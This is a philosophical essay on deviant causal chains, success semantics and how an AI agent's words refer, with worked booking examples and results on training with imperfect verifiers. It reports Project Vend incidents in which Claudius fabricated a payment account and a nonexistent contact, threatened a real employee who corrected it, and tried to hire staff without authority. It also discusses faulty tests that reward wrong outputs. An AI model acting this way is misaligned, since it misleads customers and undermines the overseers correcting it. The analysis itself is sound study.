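An agent can get a user the right table by accident. It might make two mistakes that cancel out, or its request might fail but the restaurant holds a table anyway. If the content of an agent's states depends on which of its actions succeed, we need to know whether successes like these count. Since the 1960s, philosophers of action have worked on the related problem of deviant causal chains, in which an intention brings about the intended result in the wrong way.

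### The climber and the wild pigs

The problem comes from Donald Davidson's causal theory of action. On this theory, people act intentionally when their beliefs and desires both give them a reason for what they do and cause them to do it. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* quotes Davidson's own counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands open. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man fired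 intentionally, but he doesn't seem to have killed his enemy intentionally.

John Bishop calls the climber's case basic deviance, because the chain goes wrong between the climber's mental states and the movement of his hands. The pigs are an example of non-basic deviance, where the chain goes wrong after the agent has acted. Non-basic deviance can also occur inside the body, so the body's boundary doesn't separate the two kinds. In *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, Keil reports Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea. He hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits, and then he feels better. The odd part of the chain is inside his body, but it comes after he has acted, so this is also non-basic deviance.

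For an AI agent, the closest thing to a basic action is writing a tool call or a message. Suppose an agent has been sending a user daily reminders and decides to stop. It writes a justification so long that it fills the context window, which ends the run and stops the reminders. The decision caused the intended result, but the agent never carried out the decision, just as the climber never chose to open his hands.

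Alfred Mele describes another kind of deviance, in which the agent makes a false assumption but no causal process goes astray. For example, someone might achieve their aim only because they mistook one person for another.

### Plans, sensitivity and guidance

Most proposed remedies add a condition on how an intention has to lead to its result. When the causal chain goes wrong after the action, Mele and Paul Moser require the result to come about at least roughly as the agent planned. The gunman's plan did not involve pigs, so he didn't kill his enemy intentionally.

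Keil objects that a plan leaves out almost everything that will happen. He compares plans to novels. If Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact of the matter, whereas every real person either has one or doesn't. The gunman had never thought about pigs, so his plan didn't exclude them. Carrying out any successful plan also involves details the planner did not foresee, and most of them are harmless. In Carl Ginet's example, a footballer shoots at goal and the goalkeeper touches the ball, but it goes in anyway. We would still say the footballer scored intentionally.

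To separate harmless surprises from deviant ones, Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted the same way if he had known what was going to happen. The footballer would presumably have taken the same shot. But a gunman who didn't care how his enemy died might also have fired if he had known about the pigs, so the test does not seem decisive.

Christopher Peacocke and Bishop look instead at whether the behaviour is sensitive to what the agent intends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the climber's hands would not have moved differently if the rope had been stickier, whereas someone letting go on purpose would have pulled harder. But behaviour can also follow an intention closely by a strange route. *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, by Magill, discusses a neuroscientist who detects a person's intention and manipulates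 the person's brain to make sure the action takes place. Magill thinks it matters whether the neuroscientist makes the person do something they would not otherwise have done, or only causes what would have happened anyway.

A scaffold that repairs faulty tool calls before running them can be in a position like the neuroscientist's. If it adds a missing bracket, it is only carrying out what the model wrote. But if the model tries to book a table for 31 November and the scaffold changes the date to 1 December, the scaffold has made part of the decision.

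Harry Frankfurt's remedy is to require that the agent guide the action while it happens. Kieran Setiya makes a similar point about the climber, whose desire starts the movement of his hands but doesn't go on to guide it. This requirement helps less with what happens after the action is over. When John Searle required an intention to remain effective throughout, Keil replied that a bullet flies too fast for the gunman to influence it. An AI agent is in much the same position once it has sent a booking request, whether or not the booking goes normally.

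Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution, and some doubt that there is one. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) argues that we don't need a general criterion.

### Three lucky agents

Here are three ways in which an agent could succeed by luck:

- **Two date errors.** On 12 November, a user asks for a table in three days' time. The agent wrongly takes the date to be 11 November. It also miscounts, adding four days instead of three. It books 15 November, which is the right day.
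- **A failed call.** The restaurant's server rejects a request because the phone number is in the wrong format. The tool nevertheless returns "request sent", and the agent tells the user that the table is booked. Staff looking through the rejected requests recognise the user's name and hold a table.
- **A bounced email.** The agent asks a shop for a refund at an address that the shop has closed. The email bounces, but the shop's software also opens a support ticket for it, and the refund arrives two days later.

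The remedies treat these cases differently:

| | Did events follow the plan? | Would a different request have changed the result to match? | Would the agent have acted the same way if it had known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman and pigs | No | No | Depends on what he cared about |
| Two date errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed call | Only in outline | Yes | No |
| Bounced email | No | Yes | Perhaps |

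The agent with two date errors passes every test. It asked for the 15th and got a table by the usual route. If the user had said five days, it would have added six to the 11th and correctly booked the 17th. Under the remedies, this therefore counts as an ordinary intentional booking. That seems right, but the agent still had two false beliefs. The remedies cover only the route from an intention to its result, so they don't detect those beliefs.

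The failed call is harder to classify. If the agent had asked for 8 pm, the staff would have held a table for 8 pm, so the result depended on the request. But it also depended on the staff knowing the user, which was not part of the agent's plan. If the agent had known the server would reject the phone number, it would have changed the format. The bounced email is more like the ball that the goalkeeper touched, because the message still reached the shop and had the effect the agent wanted, by a less direct route.

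We can't go back and warn a gunman about the pigs, but researchers could restore an agent's conversation to the point just before the call, add a line explaining that the server rejects phone numbers in that format, and run the agent again. Since the same text doesn't always lead to the same output, they could do this a hundred times and count how often the agent still sends the original request.

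These remedies would be circular if we used them to decide which successes determine content. To check whether a result follows a plan or whether behaviour is sensitive to an intention, we need to know what the agent plans or intends, which success semantics is supposed to explain. González de Prado Salas makes a similar complaint about Blackburn's version of the theory, which sets lucky successes aside. He finds it unclear how to identify them without assuming the content that the theory is meant to explain, and he doubts that normal successes are simply the most common ones.

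### Why one fluke doesn't refute success semantics

Success semantics may not need to exclude lucky cases, because it identifies a state's content by the condition under which actions based on that state *would* succeed, rather than by what happened on one occasion.

González de Prado Salas gives the example of someone who catches the 4 o'clock train although they believe that it leaves at 5, because their watch is an hour fast. The belief is false, but the action succeeds. Whyte, and Dokic and Engel, accept that this can happen. They claim only that if a belief is false, at least one of the actions it could lead to would fail. For example, if the traveller told a friend with an accurate watch to catch the 5 o'clock train, the friend would miss it.

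The agent with the wrong date is in the same situation. Its miscounting won't help if it tells the user that today is 11 November, or tries to use a voucher that expired that night. These actions would succeed if the date were 11 November, so that is what the agent's belief is about. The booking alone suggests otherwise, because if the date had been 11 November, the user would have needed a table on the 14th and the agent would have booked the 15th. Success semantics can attribute that failure to the miscounting, just as it attributes other failures to other false beliefs. But this works only if the agent uses the date for more than bookings.

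Nanay's version allows for lucky successes because it requires only that an action be more likely to succeed when the state that leads to it is correct. A wrong state can occasionally lead to success without this affecting its content.

Lucky cases can help settle what a state is about. Under success semantics, it was hard to tell whether the agent's note "table booked" was about the table or the restaurant's record, because diners normally need both. After the failed call there is a table but no record, and the user still gets dinner. The taxi the agent ordered and its invitation to a friend also serve their purpose. This suggests that the success of these actions depends on the table, not the record. We would lose this evidence if we didn't count successes reached by an odd route. But if the agent tried to move the booking to 8 pm through the restaurant's website, it would fail, because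 there is no record to change. So only some of the actions that the note could lead to provide evidence for the table.

A single lucky success also bears on whether content can explain success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* responds to Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that theories like Ramsey's tie content too closely to success to explain it. If a true belief is by definition one that leads to success, it seems empty to say that an agent succeeded because its belief was true. The paper argues that content can explain success, and that we need a theory like Ramsey's for it to do so. The traveller with the fast watch seems to support part of this answer. Since people sometimes succeed with false beliefs, it is informative to say that another traveller caught the train because she was right about the time.

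### Luck that happens every time

Lucky successes are a more serious problem when they happen regularly. Suppose the shop's software turns every email to the closed address into a ticket, and the agent gets a thousand refunds this way. We would describe the agent as believing that this is the shop's support address, and this belief now leads to success whenever the shop opens tickets for bounced emails. The first refund was a fluke, but after a thousand, the route through the ticket has become part of the condition for success. If the belief's content is that condition, the belief may no longer be false.

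The difference between occasional and regular luck also affects training. Suppose developers train an agent to book dinners at 7 pm. In half of the runs, a correct state leads it to ask for 19:00. In the other half, a mistaken state leads it to ask for 07:00. The correct state succeeds in 80% of its runs and fails in the rest because the restaurant is full. The mistaken state succeeds in 10% of its runs, when the restaurant happens to guess what the agent meant.

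The average success rate is 45%. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of a group, strengthening what did better and weakening what did worse. The correct state is 35 points above the average and the mistaken state 35 points below it, so training favours the correct one. If each state's share of the next round is proportional to its successes in this one, the odds in favour of the correct state increase eightfold each round, and its share rises from 50% to 89%, then 98.5%, then 99.8%. The mistaken state's occasional lucky bookings slow this slightly but don't prevent it.

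Recent work on training with unreliable checkers reaches the same conclusion more generally. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training as something like natural selection among different ways of answering. What matters is the difference between how often the checker passes correct answers and how often it passes incorrect ones:

J = (pass rate for correct answers) − (pass rate for incorrect answers)

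If J is above zero, the incorrect ways of answering disappear, and errors by the checker mainly slow this down. If J is zero, training favours neither the correct nor the incorrect ways, and if it is negative, the incorrect ways become dominant. If we treat a successful booking as a pass, J in our example is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. With equal shares, each state is half of J from the average, which gives the 35 points. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that comparison with a group helps because the rewards incorrect answers get by luck also raise the average, so they cancel out and leave a signal proportional to J.

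*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests the effect of such errors on rewards from unit tests. When the checker passed 5% of incorrect answers and failed 5% of correct ones, the model's best average score was 0.892. With both error rates at 30%, the score was 0.869, and at 50% it was 0.781. At 50%, J is zero, so a pass gives no information about whether an answer is correct. These are peak scores from runs with the same random seed, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

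Now suppose that every restaurant used in training serves only dinner and treats 07:00 as 7 pm. The mistaken state then also succeeds in 80% of its runs. Both states are exactly average, so training does not select the correct one. After release, the agent might ask a hotel that serves breakfast for a table at 07:00, and the user would miss dinner. We would like to say that the agent got the time wrong, but its training on bookings never favoured a state that distinguished evening from morning. If its states represent that difference, the content must come from somewhere else, such as the text the model learned to predict.

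An average can also hide a mistake that reliably succeeds by luck. A 10% success rate for mistaken runs might mean that every mistake succeeds one time in ten, or that one of ten equally common mistakes always succeeds and the other nine always fail. For example, the restaurant's software might put every request with a badly formatted phone number on a priority list that always gets a table. The overall success rate is still 45% at the start, but the bad phone number always succeeds, while the correct request succeeds 80% of the time. The mistake starts at 5% of runs and the correct request at 50%, but the ratio of the mistake to the correct request grows by a factor of 1.25 in each round, so the mistake is more common after 11 rounds.

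On a teleosemantic theory, a state's normal conditions are those that explain why selection kept it. For this agent, they would include the priority list, so the route that looked deviant the first time would have become the normal one.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) suggests that mistakes like this happen in practice. It studies training with test suites that accept some wrong outputs. Three unrelated models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs before training began, and the faulty tests then rewarded those outputs. So when a model's wrong output passes a faulty test, it may not be a one-time accident. Gaps in tests are also easy to miss. The models' attempts during training revealed problems in 74 tasks that had passed an earlier check.

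Whether luck is regular also depends on the type of checker. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models used as judges tend to accept incorrect solutions, while rule-based checkers tend to reject correct ones. A language model that judged a booking by how convincing the agent's report was might pass the same false report every time. A rule that accepted only "19:00" would always reject "7 pm", although both mean the same time.

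Training could preserve lucky successes like the one produced by the two date errors. *Checking the Checkers* points out that accepting a correct answer reached by flawed steps counts as a checker's mistake if the aim is to reward valid reasoning. A checker that looks only at the final date would make this mistake. An agent that always makes both errors will always book the right day. Training would even penalise a change that corrected only one of them, since the agent would then be a day out.

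If the agent used the date only to make bookings, it would be hard to say that it was making any errors. We could equally well say that its state "11 November" means 12 November, that its "add four" means add three, and that it has always been right. This reading is implausible because the agent also uses the same state for other things, such as telling the user today's date.

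## When a person carries out the last step, what does the agent refer to?

When a server rejected the agent's booking request, the user still got a table because the restaurant's staff recognised a name. The staff's help was accidental, but many agent tasks are designed for a person to finish. An agent can order more chocolate milk, but somebody else has to put it in the fridge. The outcome then depends on what that person takes the agent's words to mean, so success may be better evidence of what the person refers to than of what the agent refers to.

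### A shopkeeper without hands

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, ran in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which created Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business. The real shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout.

Claudius decided what to sell and when to reorder, changed prices on the checkout system and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. People did all the physical work. Anthropic told Claudius that staff at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee, and would answer questions for free. Claudius sent its requests with an email tool that couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs also played the part of the wholesalers, without telling Claudius.

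The shop didn't make money. Its sharpest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become popular after an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one, and priced them below cost. For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account that it had made up. It invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services".

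Six months after the first report, a second one, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), described a business in which weekly losses had become rare. Claudius now ran on newer models, had better tools and also operated machines in New York and London. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves, and a person checked each purchase because Claudius could not pay by itself.

Claudius also tried to hire an employee as its security officer after the employee reported that people were stealing from the fridge. It offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to employ people.

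### Courier or reader?

Suppose Claudius writes "please restock the chocolate milk", and someone from Andon Labs puts 30 cartons in the fridge. On what I'll call the mechanism reading, the person is one more link between the agent and the result, like the server that carries out a tool call, so Claudius still refers to the cartons. On the interpreter reading, the person works out what the message means, so the person, not Claudius, refers to the cartons. Claudius's message would then be like the octopus's "Cool idea, great job!", which means something only to its reader.

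This request can't separate the two readings, because anyone would understand it in the same way. The phrase "the usual table" is a better test. Suppose Ms Okafor always sits at table 12, and her agent writes to the restaurant, "The usual table for Ms Okafor at 7 pm, please." The message stays the same, but different hosts might read it:

| Who reads the message | Table held | What the phrase refers to on the mechanism reading | What it refers to on the interpreter reading |
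|---|---|---|---|
| A host who has served her for years | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A new host who looks up her past visits | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A new host who thinks "usual" means the table that single diners usually get | 4 | 12, but a link has failed | 4 |
| A new host who has no idea and picks table 12 at random | 12 | 12, but the link worked by luck | No table in particular |

The host who holds table 4 is a problem for the interpreter reading. If the reference is the reader's, the message was about table 4 and nobody has made a mistake. But Ms Okafor would say that the host had misunderstood, and the host would probably agree once she explained. The interpreter reading rules out this kind of misunderstanding, just as the crude causal theory of content ruled out Joan mistaking a fox for a cat.

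The mechanism reading allows for the mistake but doesn't explain it. To say that a link has failed, we need to know that it should have led to table 12, and we can't learn that from the link itself. A courier robot that looked up "usual" in a faulty list and went to table 4 would raise the same problem. The phrase was already about table 12 before anyone at the restaurant opened the message, because Ms Okafor usually sits there.

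The interpreter reading does seem right about some messages. Suppose Ms Okafor asks only for somewhere quiet, the agent writes "the quiet table, please", and several of the restaurant's tables might qualify. The host chooses the one behind the coat rack. Nothing in Ms Okafor's request or the agent's message picked out that table, so the host decided what the phrase referred to.

The more the people at the end of the chain understand, the less we can infer about the agent's own states from its success, because their knowledge can make up for what the agent doesn't represent. Suppose the restaurant has 20 tables, and hosts who don't know Ms Okafor pick one at random. An agent that finds out the number and writes "table 12" gets the right table every time. If no host knows her, "the usual table" works only 5% of the time. If 90% of the hosts know her, it works 90.5% of the time, and if 99% do,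 it works about 99% of the time. At 99%, training on successful dinners would hardly favour an agent that kept track of which table was hers.

People also correct an agent's errors. If the agent wrote "table 21", a host who knew Ms Okafor would probably read it as 12. The host would then have made part of the decision, as the scaffold does when it changes an impossible date before running a tool call.

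### Words on loan

People rely on each other in a similar way when they use words they only half understand. Most people have never been near uranium and couldn't distinguish it from other heavy grey metals, but they can still ask whether a country is enriching uranium. Someone who thinks that uranium glows green has a false belief about uranium, not a true belief about some other substance that glows. Philosophers call this deferential reference, because the speakers defer to people who know more. Claudius's customers were in much the same position with tungsten. It is almost exactly as dense as uranium, so few of them could have told a cube of one from a cube of the other, but they were certainly asking for tungsten.

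Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain where this idea comes from. They imagine Luke, who knows nothing about the logician Peano except one sentence he has read, that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The sentence is false, because it was Gödel who proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. If he referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, he would be saying something true about Gödel. On Saul Kripke's explanation, Luke refers to Peano because someone first gave Peano the name and it then passed from speaker to speaker until it reached Luke.

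Hilary Putnam argued that much the same applies to words for kinds of things. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they say something false if they point to an elm and call it a beech. In his best-known example, a planet called Twin Earth is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a liquid with a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids people on each planet have used it for.

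Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts. In his example, a patient believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only joints, so his belief is false, but it can be false in this way only if it is about arthritis. What he believes therefore depends partly on how other people use the word. If Burge is right, people might affect the content of an agent's stored notes as well as the meaning of its messages.

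### Can a language model borrow?

Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model is like Luke or like ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell Luke's sentence. The ants haven't said anything about Peano. A common reason for comparing models with the ants is that a model receives only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these strings have histories that connect them to people and things, whether or not the model can trace them. Luke can't trace his use of "Peano" back to Peano either.

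The question is whether the model is connected to that history in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-looking conversations are some evidence, but not proof, that it belongs to a community of speakers. A sceptic might say that a speaker must at least implicitly intend to use a word as other people do. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have such intentions, and warn against setting a standard that young children would fail. They also limit their conclusion to words. The word "Peano" in a model's output might refer to Peano even if the model itself doesn't refer to anyone.

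In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch argues that a language model can use names to refer without having intentions. Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I haven't borrowed its reference. Koch argues that this intention matters only because it provides continuity between earlier and later uses. In a language model, he argues, training provides that continuity, because developers build the model to use words as the training texts use them. A name then keeps its reference unless the speaker intends to use it differently, and Koch assumes that models have no intentions. He extends the argument to words for natural kinds, such as "gold", and social kinds, such as "money". It would probably cover "reservation" as well.

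According to Koch, a chatbot could also borrow a name from a user's message. He adds that this reference would last only for that chat, since developers usually don't add users' messages to the training data. An agent with a memory could keep the name for longer. If Ms Okafor tells her agent that she calls table 12 "the lookout", and the scaffold saves this, the agent can still use that name to refer to table 12 months later.

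Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, agrees that models' words refer but rejects Koch's reason. He doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as the people who wrote the texts. Models build vectors from statistics, which is probably not how children learn. A model without perception can't call a beach ball red in the same way as someone who can see it. If Koch is right that models have no mental states, they also can't apologise or warn as people do.

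This objection is probably weaker than it looks, because passing on a word's reference doesn't require using the word in every way that people do. A photocopier doesn't learn or use language the way a child does, but the name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page still refers to the poet. Many current models also process images, so the beach ball example is less convincing for them than for text-only models.

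Green's own account uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. It requires neither a causal chain nor an intention. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing that it means "the dog barks", and he would still have said something true or false. If dust happened to settle in the shape of the same letters, there would be no sentence. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their words have their usual meanings. An advantage of his account is that it also covers words that don't seem to have referents, such as "not" and "every".

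For a booking, though, the usual meanings of the words aren't enough. "The usual table" has the same meaning in every restaurant, but the agent needs it to refer to table 12 in this one. Green recognises the general problem. "The metal is not warm enough" means one thing about a plate of food and another in a forge, and speakers' goals settle which is meant. He doesn't expect language models to settle this themselves, since that would require goals, but suggests that it may often be enough if the people they talk to do.

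That is close to the interpreter reading, but only for the part of a message that depends on the occasion. It also matters who does the interpreting. Ms Okafor settles what "the usual table" refers to, and the host settles what "the quiet table" refers to. An agent could settle some of this itself, for example by asking the host whether table 12 is still the one by the window.

### A code that nobody has used before

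When a name is new, a speaker can't take its reference from earlier users. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss such names as a problem for the view that language models, like libraries, only pass on meaning that people have put there. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though the training data presumably contained no such use of it.

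An agent that hires people could easily do something similar. Suppose it sends a worker called Tomasz the message "Job K-41: collect the parcel from locker 9 on Mill Street by 3 pm and take it to reception." Tomasz later writes "K-41 done" and puts the code on his invoice. The client who wanted the parcel never sees the code. No earlier text used "K-41" for this job, so the code can't have got its reference from training data.

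Lederman and Mahowald consider four other ways in which people might supply the reference of a new name:

- **People who rated the model's answers in training.** This would fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's emphasis on training for accuracy. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without any human feedback also produce text that seems meaningful.
- **The developers.** A thermometer can report a temperature that nobody has thought of, because its maker intended its numbers to stand for temperatures. But if one team builds a model to chat and another builds the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, it would be odd if only the first model's new names referred.
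- **The person who wrote the prompt.** Tomasz's client might have intended the agent to find a worker, but not to invent a code. Lederman and Mahowald add that a randomly generated prompt could lead to the same name, with no writer's intention behind it.
- **The reader.** They find this the most promising of the four, but it may make too many things meaningful. If a species of frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before it rained, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

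The job code raises another difficulty for the view that the reader supplies the reference. Suppose Tomasz opens locker 6 by mistake, delivers the wrong parcel and writes "K-41 done". If the code referred to whatever he took it to refer to, his report would be true. But if someone showed him the original message, he would admit that he had done the wrong job, because he was trying to use the code as the agent had introduced it. So Tomasz borrows the code's reference from the agent. He has nobody else to defer to, since the client has never seen the code.

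But people can defer to a machine that refers to nothing. Customers at a deli counter accept that whoever holds ticket 41 is number 41, yet nobody thinks the ticket machine refers to the customers. The agent may be different because it invented its code without being asked, whereas a shopkeeper set up the ticket numbering.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest a simpler explanation, that the model has intentions and introduces names as people do. This is easiest to accept if we adopt interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions in many circumstances and is easy to use. If we assume that the agent intends "K-41" to refer to the parcel job, we can predict that it will record the parcel as delivered when Tomasz reports, and that it will write to him,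 not to the client's plumber, if the parcel doesn't arrive. We couldn't feasibly get those predictions from the model's parameters. Interpretationism doesn't require the agent to be conscious.

Claudius shows how such explanations can fail. An employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since nearly all of its customers worked for Anthropic. Claudius praised the point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Saying that it intended to stop would have led us to the wrong prediction. Lederman and Mahowald accept that a system with beliefs can sometimes be inconsistent, but the more often this happens, the weaker the case that it has intentions.

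Those who deny that models have intentions must either deny that names coined by models refer or explain how a name can be introduced without anyone intending it. Koch briefly suggests that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, and users could then pick up the name. "K-41" fits this account well because the agent's message describes the job. If there were no locker 9, the description would fit nothing, and the code might not refer to any job until Tomasz and the agent had worked out which locker the parcel was in.

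### What acting adds to a borrowed word

Acting adds very little to the reference of a general word such as "tungsten". If Claudius's words borrow their reference as Koch suggests, its order for tungsten cubes was about tungsten before any cubes arrived, and would still have been about tungsten if someone had delivered steel.

An action can also succeed without changing what a borrowed name refers to. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products online. Suppose it then wrote to one of them by name, and Andon Labs answered instead and brought the milk. The order would have succeeded, but the name would still have referred to the Dutch seller, which knew nothing about it. If the name referred to whoever made the order succeed, it would refer to Andon Labs, and it clearly doesn't.

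Acting matters more when the agent needs to refer to one particular thing, such as the payment account in Claudius's instructions. Claudius had borrowed all the ordinary words in those instructions, and its customers understood what it was asking them to do. But the shop had no such account, and the customers' understanding could not supply one. A customer's attempt to pay could reveal the mistake, whereas a conversation about the account might have continued for weeks without revealing it.

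An account name also works differently from a person's name. A payment service looks up the exact characters, regardless of where the sender got them. If the invented account name had happened to belong to a stranger, the money would have gone to the stranger, although nothing had ever connected Claudius to that person. The mechanism reading fits this case well, because the customer only has to copy the characters into an app. To act on "the usual table", somebody has to know the history of the phrase.

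A person can also correct a mistaken use directly. During the second phase, Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new AI manager that would be Claudius's CEO. One employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for it. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO, and the people overseeing the project had to put the AI manager back in the job. Their correction worked because they decided who the CEO was. But correction doesn't always work, and Claudius wouldn't accept the real employee's correction about Sarah.

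Over time, acting could change what a borrowed name refers to. Koch considers Gareth Evans's theory that a name refers to the dominant source of the information a speaker associates with it, and adapts it to language models by treating the patterns of words around a name as the information. Suppose an agent first meets the name "Rosa's" in reviews of one restaurant, but then spends a year booking tables at another Rosa's in the next town. Its notes about "Rosa's" now record which tables are near the kitchen there and how often the staff give bookings away. On Evans's theory, the name in those notes probably refers to the second restaurant, although the agent borrowed it from people writing about the first. Most of this information would have come from messages by staff and diners, but Evans's theory allows a speaker's information to come from other people.

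Borrowing words and acting therefore seem to contribute differently to reference. Because its words are borrowed, an agent can say something false before it has ever succeeded at anything. By acting, it can find out which particular thing its words have to pick out, especially when people stop filling in what its words leave out. Suppose a new host gives Ms Okafor table 4, she complains to her agent, and the next time it writes "table 12, by the window". Her complaint reached the agent only as words, and "table" and "window" are still borrowed, but the new message would get her the right table even from a host who had never heard of her.

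## How long can the causal chain be?

A booking agent's tool call is only five links away from the diner's seat, but agents can take on tasks with much longer causal chains. An agent that orders wine for a wedding depends on an importer, a shipping company, customs officers, a warehouse and a driver, and the guests may not drink the wine until months after the order. If the agent writes "wine ordered for the wedding" in its notes, it isn't obvious that the note can be about the bottles that end up on the tables.

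A chain can be long in at least five senses. It can have many links. Its links can be noisy, so they sometimes fail or garble what they pass on. The outcome can come late. Other causes might bring about the same outcome, so the agent's action makes little difference. And news of the outcome may never get back to the agent or its developers. These don't have to go together. A bank transfer may pass through dozens of computers and almost never go astray, while a message passed through one distracted waiter has a single link and often gets lost.

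### Which kinds of length matter to which theory

| Kind of length | Effect on success semantics | Effect on teleosemantics |
|---|---|---|
| Many links | More conditions that all the agent's later actions share | None by itself |
| Noise | True beliefs lead to success less often | Weaker selection in each run |
| Delay | None, except on basic desires | Credit may go to the wrong step |
| Other causes | Success is weaker evidence of content | A correct state has less advantage over a mistaken one |
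| No news | None, except on basic desires | Training can't select for the outcome |

According to success semantics, content depends on whether an action *would* succeed, so it doesn't matter when the outcome comes or whether anyone reports it. A wish to be cremated can have content even though the person will never know whether it came true. Delayed or unreported outcomes are a problem only for Whyte's basic desires, whose satisfaction has to reinforce behaviour.

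Noise is a bigger problem for Whyte than for Nanay, because every noisy link is another way for an action based on true beliefs to fail. Nanay requires only that the chance of success go up. Suppose each link works with probability 0.95, and 30% of diners without a working booking get a table by walking in. A booking then raises the chance of a seat from 30% to 84% with five links, and to 55% with 20, so even the longer chain passes Nanay's test. But if the restaurant always had free tables, every diner would get a seat with or without a booking, and we could learn nothing from their success about what the agent represented.

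Teleosemantics can allow for very long causal chains, since a heart contributes to an animal's offspring through many steps over many years. Missing reports are a much more serious problem for an agent than for an animal. A frog that misses a fly goes hungry whether or not anybody reports it, but when an agent's mistake leaves a diner hungry, the failure doesn't affect the agent's parameters unless somebody tells the developers.

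A longer causal chain also contains more things that a word might refer to. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, points out that uses of the word "gold" are causally related to many things besides gold, and that nothing in these relations determines which one is the right one. Jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks can lead someone to use the word, for example, but it doesn't refer to them. He follows Putnam's later view that the explanation must include the speaker's desire to refer to that metal. For an AI agent, that would mean establishing what it wants before establishing what its words refer to.

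### Twenty careful links or five careless ones

The effect of adding links depends on how reliable they are. The calculations below illustrate this with invented error rates and are not taken from the literature.

If each link works with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a chain of five links works 77% of the time and a chain of 20 works 36% of the time. At 0.999 per link, a chain of 20 works 98% of the time, so a long chain can be more reliable than a short one if its links are more reliable. These percentages are only a rough guide, because links may fail together, as when a power cut stops both the server and the kitchen.

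News about the outcome has to travel in the opposite direction. Suppose that a diner's answer to "Was there a table?" passes from person to person before it reaches the agent, and that each person turns a yes into a no, or a no into a yes, 5% of the time. We can measure what survives in bits. One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the answer has a probability e of being wrong, it carries less:

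information = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

This is 1 when e is 0, and 0 when e is 0.5, because an answer that is wrong half of the time is no better than a coin toss. Two mistakes cancel out, so after n people the probability of a wrong answer is:

e = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 2

| Links | Error per link | Chance that no link makes a mistake | Chance that the final answer is right | Information left |
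|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% | 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 5 | 5% | 77% | 80% | 0.27 bits |
| 20 | 5% | 36% | 56% | 0.01 bits |
| 20 | 0.1% | 98% | 98% | 0.86 bits |

After 20 links that each have a 5% chance of error, the answer is right 56% of the time, but in 20% of all cases it is right only because the errors cancelled out.

The agent can't restore the lost information by thinking harder about the answer, because whatever it works out depends on the dinner only through that answer. If a "yes" arrives, it may have started as a "yes" or as a "no", and any calculation the agent does will come out the same in both cases. The agent might know that restaurants usually keep their promises, but it knew that before the answer arrived. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z can't carry more information about X than Y does:

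I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The inequality also helps explain why purely informational theories assign contents too near the agent, as Artiga and Sebastián complain. If an agent's note depends on the table only through a message, the note can't carry more information about the table than the message does.

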